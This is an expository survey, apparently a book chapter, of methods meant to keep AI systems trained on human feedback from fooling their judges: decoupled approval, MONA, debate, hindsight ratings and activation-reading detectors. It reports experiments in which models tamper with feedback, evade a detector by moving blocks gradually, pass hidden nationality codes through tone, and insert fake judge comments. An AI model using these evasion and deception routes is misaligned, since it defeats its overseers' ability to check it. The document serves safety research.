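*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes decoupled approval, which lets the judge see what the system proposes. At each step, the system picks two actions independently but with the same probabilities. It carries out one and asks the judge to rate the other. Training uses only that rating.

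Suppose a system can either do its work or press a button that adds 10 to the recorded rating. The supervisor rates work at 1 and pressing the button at 0, and the system starts by doing each half the time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, work scores 1 and pressing the button scores 10, so the system learns to press it. Under decoupled approval, the system chooses which action to take independently of which action it asks the supervisor to rate. It presses the button half the time whichever action is being rated, so both ratings rise by 5 on average, to 6 for work and 5 for pressing. Training therefore favours work by one point, the same as the difference between the supervisor's true ratings.

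Uesato and colleagues prove that whenever tampering changes all ratings by the same amount, the average update is the same as it would be without tampering.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor represented the feedback, so the agent could change its score by moving a block. The table shows how often each agent tampered and how much real reward it collected.

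| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average real reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
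| Ordinary, with feedback the agent could not reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval. Each rating already reflected an action's long-term value, so training could ignore later rewards, and the agent had no reason to seek chances to tamper. Decoupling removed much of the tampering that remained. The better decoupled version tampered as little as the agent with secure feedback, but collected about 7% less reward. The agent with the detector learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time.

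The approval in these tests came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. Real supervisors would have to judge actions that the system did not take by imagining what would have followed. The agents also needed feedback throughout about 100 million steps of experience, which is more than any group of people could supply.

Persuasion breaks the main assumption, because a persuasive story raises the rating of one answer only. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing", and they suspect that the method may still work if these actions are rare enough. In the library example, suppose judges read the model's actual answers, some of which include the story about extended hours, and then rate the bare answers "five" and "eight". If fewer than about 32% of the actual answers include the story, "five" gets the higher average rating, and training makes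 the story rarer. Above that share, training favours the false answer, "eight".

Even this limited protection works only if judges rate the answer without the story that comes with it. If they have to rate the full text of the false answer, story included, 85% accept it, however rare it was before. Decoupled approval was designed for systems that tamper with the channel carrying the feedback, but an answer can persuade the judge who reads it without any tampering.

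### Scoring an answer as if it had changed nobody's mind

A developer could also let the model influence people but give it no credit for doing so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs are one of their examples. Their method scores each action by

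score(a) = U(a, Z₀)

where U is the usual reward and Z₀ is the state the delicate part would have been in if the system had taken some default action instead. The action still earns credit for its other effects.

In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, they score the short way during training as if the person were still blocking it, and the agent takes the long way for 1 point. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it responds to changes it had no incentive to cause.

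In the library example, the method would treat the judge's beliefs as delicate and silence as the default action. The false answer would then score 30%, the share of judges who would accept it without the story, and the true answer would score 60%. But like blind labelling, the method removes the reward for evidence as well as the reward for tricks. A dated photograph of the notice on the door would not raise an answer's score, because it also works by changing what the judge believes.

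It also requires estimating how a persuaded person would have reacted without the persuasion, which nobody can observe directly. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that when several steps are involved, experiments generally can't provide this estimate without further assumptions. They suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or freezing that part at its initial value.

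They tried all three in the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues. Population-based training chose which recommenders to keep by scoring them as if their recommendations had not changed users' interests. This slowed the change in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, slowed the change at first but ended up causing more of it.

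None of the versions stopped users' interests from changing. Simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that undirected influence does it little harm. The town hall loop fails this test because ordinary retraining moves the estimate to 0.5 without rewarding anyone for moving it. A path-specific objective would therefore not stop that drift.

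### Approving each step before its results are known

Some manipulation takes more than one message. A model might mention the library's extended hours early in a conversation and give the false closing time later. Ordinary reinforcement learning over the whole conversation credits the first message with the approval the second one receives. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to withhold that credit.

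Let r be the immediate reward for a step. Ordinary training scores the step by r plus all the rewards that follow. MONA scores it by

r + the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later

The overseer must give this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. The early remark about extended hours then gets only the reward the overseer thinks it deserves, with nothing extra for making a later falsehood more believable. Unlike a blind labeller, the overseer doesn't have to come up with the plan. Farquhar and colleagues expect the best version to have people judge how useful a step is, because judging a plan is easier than producing one and carrying it out.

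In the first MONA experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It was rewarded first for writing correct tests and then for how many of them its program passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model had a lower measured score but did better on the held-back tests, although both models received the same feedback.

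In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Another model penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to signal the nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model didn't do this, and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

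The hidden code came back when the researchers based approval on results. They had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and rated the rewritten text by how well the copy did. The model being trained then learned to pass the nationality to the fixed copy. An overseer who waits to see whether a step works before rating it therefore restores the incentive that MONA removes.

The third experiment used a small grid on which an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in, so an agent that first blocked the camera's view could score with two blocks. MONA agents did not learn this trick, but agents that looked further ahead did. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents had to look further ahead to do the task at all. Poor approval therefore reduces performance, and a developer who compensates by making agents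 look further ahead gives up some of the safety.

Even with a good overseer, a model trained with MONA won't learn a strategy whose value the overseer can't see. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They therefore advised against using it on the systems of 2025, when developers could still detect and correct most misbehaviour, and presented it as preparation for more capable systems.

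MONA does not help when the model can manipulate the overseer in a single reply. The model still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of the step being rated, and Farquhar and colleagues say that the method can't prevent sycophancy. A chatbot that tells the story about extended hours and gives the false closing time in the same message would earn the same approval as before.

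## Helping judges recognise false answers

Judges who never read a model's answers can't be fooled by them, but they also miss what they could learn from them. Developers who want judges to read the answers need another way to keep false ones from winning approval.

On the 30 questions that judges couldn't check, they accepted 60% of the honest model's answers and 85% of the flattering model's. A warning that AI systems often make things up might lower both figures by 20 points, to 40% and 65%. Judges would accept fewer false answers, but these would still be 25 points ahead, so training would still favour them. If the judges instead got help that lowered acceptance of true answers to 55% and of false ones to 45%, training would favour the true answers. A method helps only if it lowers acceptance of false answers by more than it lowers acceptance of true ones, and on these questions the difference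 has to exceed 25 points for training to favour true answers.

### Training a critic to object

In debate, a second model argues against the first one's answer, and the judge reads both sides before deciding. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. In the paper's version, one model plays two roles, writing an answer as the solver and objecting to it as the critic. The judge, another language model, votes eight times on whether the answer is right. If a share r of the votes accepts the answer, the solver's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r, so six accepting votes out of eight give the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

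The critic gains by discrediting any answer, right or wrong, so this reward favours the truth only if false answers are easier to discredit, which is the hope. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) describe the argument that when both debaters are trained to win, keeping a deception consistent should become harder than exposing it. Arithmetic is the ideal case. If the solver claims that 8,051 is a prime number, the critic only has to write "83 × 97", and no such pair would exist if the claim were true. In the library example, the critic could ask where the library announced its longer hours, and the solver would have to invent more details for the judge to check.

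Some false claims have no short refutation. In an obfuscated argument, a long chain of plausible steps leads to a false conclusion, and neither debater can find the faulty step. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct argument. *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) mentions this problem as a reason people may struggle to judge debates about unfamiliar technology. The two debaters might also collude, or each might manipulate the judge in a different direction.

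### Debates judged by people

In the first experiments, short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a story with help from either two debaters or a single consultant, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. They were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after hearing one human consultant. With AI debaters and consultants, the figures were 78% and 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. Debate may not have helped there because the AI debaters brought out too little of the evidence. They quoted the story less than half as densely as the human debaters did, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations, against 3% for people.

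Later AI debaters did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where human judges were more accurate after AI debates than after hearing a single AI consultant. The judges had particular trouble with consultants who argued for the wrong answer.

Rahman and colleagues tested debate on a subject where people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o either argued both sides over three rounds or acted as a single adviser arguing one randomly chosen side. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in the 448 sessions with a single adviser.

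The published breakdown also makes it possible to calculate how often judges accepted true and false positions:

| | Accepted the position when it was true | Accepted the position when it was false |
|---|---|---|
| Before hearing the single adviser argue for it | 62% | 39% |
| After hearing the single adviser | 84% | 63% |
| After a debate | 70% | 30% |

The single adviser raised acceptance of true positions by 22 points and of false ones by 24, so its arguments were about equally persuasive whether its position was true or false. Arguing for a claim instead of against it moved acceptance by about 46 points, and because the adviser's side was random, this gives a rough feedback coefficient (β) of 0.46. Compared with the single adviser, debate lowered acceptance of true positions by 14 points and of false ones by 33, so it passes the test by 19 points. On the 30 uncheckable questions, however,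 the same reductions would still leave false answers accepted more often than true ones, at 52% against 46%.

The benefit was also larger for people with mainstream views than for sceptics. People with mainstream views reached 71% final accuracy with debate and 56% with the single adviser, mainly because they abandoned a correct belief less often (in 8.6% of debates, against 22.9% of adviser sessions). Among sceptics, accuracy was only 4.7 points higher with debate, which could be due to chance. Nobody had trained these debaters to win, so the study doesn't show whether the advantage would survive such training.

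### Training against a judge with a critic

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters to win, using a language model as the judge. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before training. Training a single consultant to be more convincing did not produce a similar gain. However, the judge did almost as well when it read two opposing arguments whose writers had not seen each other's work. The benefit may therefore come mostly from reading the evidence for both sides, and refutation may add little.

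Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their results with model judges were consistent with this. Changing the judge's size or instructions hardly affected the quality of its verdicts after a debate, but did affect it when the judge heard only from a consultant.

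Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, asked whether a critic could stop a model from learning to fool its judge during a long training run. A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash served as both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure results.

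Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's or the critic's. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. It also learned to use authoritative language and to declare problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

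With a critic, the judge remained much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7% on new problems, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. The critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on a judge. The two-point gain is small, but staying near the peak matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training at the right moment.

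Having the judge compare two of the solver's answers, as judges in RLHF usually do, did not have this effect. The solver learned to fool the judge even faster than when the judge saw one answer, because the judge's choice depended on things other than correctness. Using critics that were not trained alongside the solver was also no better than using no critic.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials, it won almost every exchange by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues limited it to 50 to 150 words, which stopped this but left it little room to explain a subtle mistake. They think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. One set of instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it got no reward for conceding. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped,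 and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and shortening its replies, the critic began to invent quotations and put false accusations in capital letters. Letting the solver reply to the critic helped, bringing the solver's accuracy close to what it had reached with the stronger judge and no reply.

Another test rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether the answer was true or false. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model quickly learned to classify answers correctly when that was its only task. Detecting a false answer is evidently easier than convincing a judge that it is false. This matters because a critic that detects a false answer can affect training only through the judge's verdict.

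Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics, with a less encouraging result. According to Kenton and colleagues, accuracy rose in that study, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues note that the solver had almost mastered the study's easier problems before training began. They also expect debate to be harder outside mathematics, where a judge may struggle to tell plausible arguments from sound ones.

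None of these experiments trained debaters on human verdicts. The human studies show that people can benefit from hearing both sides, and the DeepMind study shows that a critic can protect a model judge during training. We do not yet know whether a critic trained on human verdicts would protect people or learn to fool them.

### Rating an answer after its consequences

Developers could help judges recognise false answers by collecting ratings after the judges have acted on the answers. Suppose a model falsely tells a user that the library closes at eight, and the user considers going at seven. Borrowing a book is worth 1 point to the user, a wasted journey −1, and staying at home 0. The false answer makes the user 90% sure that the library will be open, so the journey seems worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The true answer would keep the user at home, which is worth 0. A user who rates immediately would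 therefore rate the false answer above the true one (0.8 against 0), but would rate it below the true one after finding the doors locked (−1 against 0).

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe this difference in general terms. If U is how well things turn out for the user, then

immediate rating = average U over what the judge now believes about the world

hindsight rating = average U over what is likely to happen in the world

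The model's answer can change the first average by changing what the judge believes, but the second only by changing what the user does.

Collecting real consequences would take time and could harm people, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. One language model plays the user, who chats with an assistant and makes a decision. A simulator then predicts the outcome, and the judge rates the conversation after seeing it. The simulator doesn't rely on the assistant's claims, so the assistant can't improve its rating by giving the simulator false information.

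In the main experiment, an assistant helped users shop for products whose features they couldn't see. Training on immediate ratings made the assistant more likely to claim, for example, that a television had the required resolution when it didn't. The ratings rose, but the users' real benefit fell below zero. Training on hindsight ratings raised both the ratings and the benefit. In both cases, the ratings came from a large language model, Llama 3.1 70B.

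Liang and colleagues then tested the resulting assistants on 200 people, who rated them before and after learning whether a product they had bought met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
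| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two assistants apart at first. After learning the outcome, they lowered the misleading assistant's rating by more than a point and barely changed the other's, which is what a judging method should achieve. The improvement also carried over to some tests unrelated to shopping. On one set of questions about false or invented information, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight training and fell to 0.43 with ordinary training.

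However, people who decided not to buy anything learned nothing new before their second rating, so they would not have seen the harm if an assistant had talked them out of a good purchase. Williams and colleagues' booking model learned this kind of trick. A hindsight rating could reveal it only if the simulator also showed users what they had missed.

The assistant can't mislead the simulator, but the simulator can still be wrong, and training will favour advice that leads to outcomes the simulator overrates. If it simulated every television as lasting ten years, the assistant could get high ratings by recommending unreliable ones. The shopping experiment gave each product a short list of known features, which made outcomes unusually easy to simulate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple query to a simulator may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

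Waiting for real outcomes avoids these mistakes but can take too long. Cursor retrains one of its models every five hours, but someone who follows bad advice about a pension may not find out it was bad for decades. Some falsehoods never have a visible consequence. Someone who wrongly believes that the town hall burned down in 1911 may never do anything that reveals the mistake. In the diamond vault, a theft hidden from the camera today could still be hidden next year, and a later rating would then be just as wrong as an immediate one.

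### Teaching people to recognise manipulation

Judges might also resist tricks better if they had seen them before. *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* proposes finding the tricks deliberately:

1. In a secure setting, developers train a persuader model to convince people of statements they already know to be true or false, and let it manipulate them if that works.
2. A second model analyses the conversations and describes the techniques in terms that people can understand.
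3. Developers teach human judges to recognise these techniques, and train smaller detector models to flag them.
4. The persuader trains again, now against people who have the detectors' help, and the process repeats until it stops finding new techniques.

The developers would never release the persuader. They would repeat the process for each new generation of models, so that judges and detectors would encounter each generation's tricks before the public used those models.

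The proposal distinguishes symmetric persuasion techniques, which work almost as well for falsehoods as for truths, from asymmetric ones, such as deductive reasoning, which work much better for truths. In the library example, the confident tone is symmetric and the dated photograph is asymmetric. Developers can measure the difference by comparing how much a technique raises acceptance of statements known to be true and of statements known to be false. They could then train models to use the asymmetric techniques, which would also make debates easier to judge.

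Teaching people to resist a symmetric technique can still backfire. The AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested seemed to persuade people mainly by supplying a lot of information. If judges learned to distrust answers full of facts, they would also reject many true ones. Training would help more if it taught judges to check a few of the claims, because true ones are more likely to pass.

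No experiment has yet tested the whole procedure. The students in Jones and colleagues' study became more careful, but mainly with assistants that had already been wrong. That caution would be of little use against an assistant that was usually right.

The proposal lists several of its own limits. The method would not work on a superintelligent AI, and some techniques might be impossible for people to understand. A model might use a technique in deployment that it had not used during testing, because different techniques suit different situations. Experiments with people also take time, and a newly discovered technique could leak before anyone had a defence against it. The method would also miss a model that manipulates by omission, for example one that discredits a group by never mentioning anything good about it, because its answers might contain no false statement or recognisable trick.

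### Asking what the model has computed

These methods all improve the judge, but a human simulator could imitate the improved judge and still fail to report a diamond theft disguised well enough to fool that judge. The Alignment Research Center already assumes that the simulator may imitate people with as much AI help as developers can give them. Researchers therefore still want an honest reporter, however good the judges become.

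In early 2022 the Center offered prizes for ways to train such a reporter. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but it described a counterexample to each main kind of proposal.

The most popular strategy was to reward the reporter when its answers helped another AI with a task, such as guessing the activations of the vault's predictor. Activations are the numbers a model calculates as it processes its input. A human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or a thief has hacked the camera, so the other AI seems to learn less from it than it would from an honest reporter.

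In the counterexample, the reporter hides a code in its answers. It could say "The diamond is still there" when the camera is working and "Yes, it's there" when someone has hacked it. People would read both as the same answer, but the other AI would learn the difference. Developers could prevent this by allowing only yes or no answers. The reporter could then hide the information in its answers to questions that people can't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The Center was less sure that this harder code would be practical, and gave prizes only to proposals that ruled out the simple one.

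Another strategy was to check how a reporter's answers change when the world changes slightly. Suppose a robber puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. An honest reporter would answer "stolen" all ten times, but a human simulator would switch to "safe" on the tenth, although the last two thefts are almost the same. Training could penalise such jumps by comparing cases in which the predictor's activations are very similar.

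However, similar activations can describe different events. If the predictor represents the world in something like sentences, adding the word "not" changes the activations only slightly but reverses the meaning. An honest reporter's answer should then change sharply, so the penalty could favour the human simulator.

These counterexamples show that a strategy could fail, but not how often it would. The Center was looking for a method that would work even under pessimistic assumptions, and real models may be easier to interpret.

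### Reading internal activity in current models

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method called a natural language autoencoder, which resembles the prize's most popular strategy. It consists of two modified copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. The hidden-code problem therefore applies in principle, since the two copies could come to share meanings that no human reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nothing in the training explicitly rewards explanations for being faithful or easy to interpret, but they found that the explanations became more informative as training went on.

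Anthropic tested the method on a model that researchers had given a hidden motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with the explanations found the motive 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without them, so most audits still failed. The explanations sometimes mentioned things that were not in the text the model had read, so the company looked for recurring themes and checked them with other methods. Producing the explanations was also too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training.

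Such tools have since become more important to the company. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic explains that its interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that can be useful within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so problems are harder to catch by reading what they write. Anthropic now runs monitors that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

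Detectors that need less computation look for one particular signal. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating on a task. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, built probes that detect this signal while a model is running. Wen and colleagues' earlier probe had done little better than guessing at finding wrong programs that fooled human judges.

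The two results need not conflict. A model that deliberately cheats probably represents the cheating somewhere in its activations, but one that has learned by trial and error to write convincing programs may have no internal sign that a particular program is wrong. Similarly, if training reinforced the library answer's remark about extended hours simply because judges liked it, the model might have no information about the real closing time for even a perfect reporter to reveal.

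### When the detector becomes part of the reward

If a detector works, developers may be tempted to train on it by giving flagged answers no reward. Suppose it flags 90% of false answers and 5% of true ones. On the 30 uncheckable questions, true answers would then earn 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 on average and false ones 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.085, so training would strongly favour true answers.

But suppose that one false answer in a hundred takes a form that the detector flags only 20% of the time. Such answers earn 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, more than true answers do, so training makes them more common. Once nearly all the false answers take this form, the detector, which used to catch 90% of false answers, catches only 20%. The developer may see fewer flags and conclude that the model has become more honest. The same could happen with any kind of false answer that escapes the detector more than about two-thirds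 of the time.

A detector that reads internal activity faces the same problem, because training can change the activity as well as the answer. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on Anthropic's method, warns that rewarding models for harmless-looking explanations would encourage them to satisfy whoever reads the explanations. Some entrants to the prize proposed penalising a reporter if its internal workings helped another model to predict what people would believe, since this would suggest that the reporter was a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center replied that, in theory, the penalty could teach the reporter to hide the simulation by scrambling it, so that the reporter gave the same answers but its workings were useless to the other model.

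The 2022 proposal for hardening human defences includes rewarding models for avoiding the techniques that its detectors recognise. To keep the detectors effective, new persuaders would be trained against each new detector, and people would check random samples of the detectors' work. Kenton and colleagues' results give some support to the repeated training, since only critics trained alongside the solver did better than no critic. But their critic also learned to exploit the judge, so updating a detector does not guarantee that it will stay accurate.

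Developers can also keep a detector out of the reward and use it only to choose which answers people should inspect. Training then doesn't directly reward the model for evading the detector. But developers can still select for evasion when they choose which version of a model to release. If they train twenty versions and release the one with the fewest flags, it may be the most honest version or the one whose falsehoods the detector is worst at finding.
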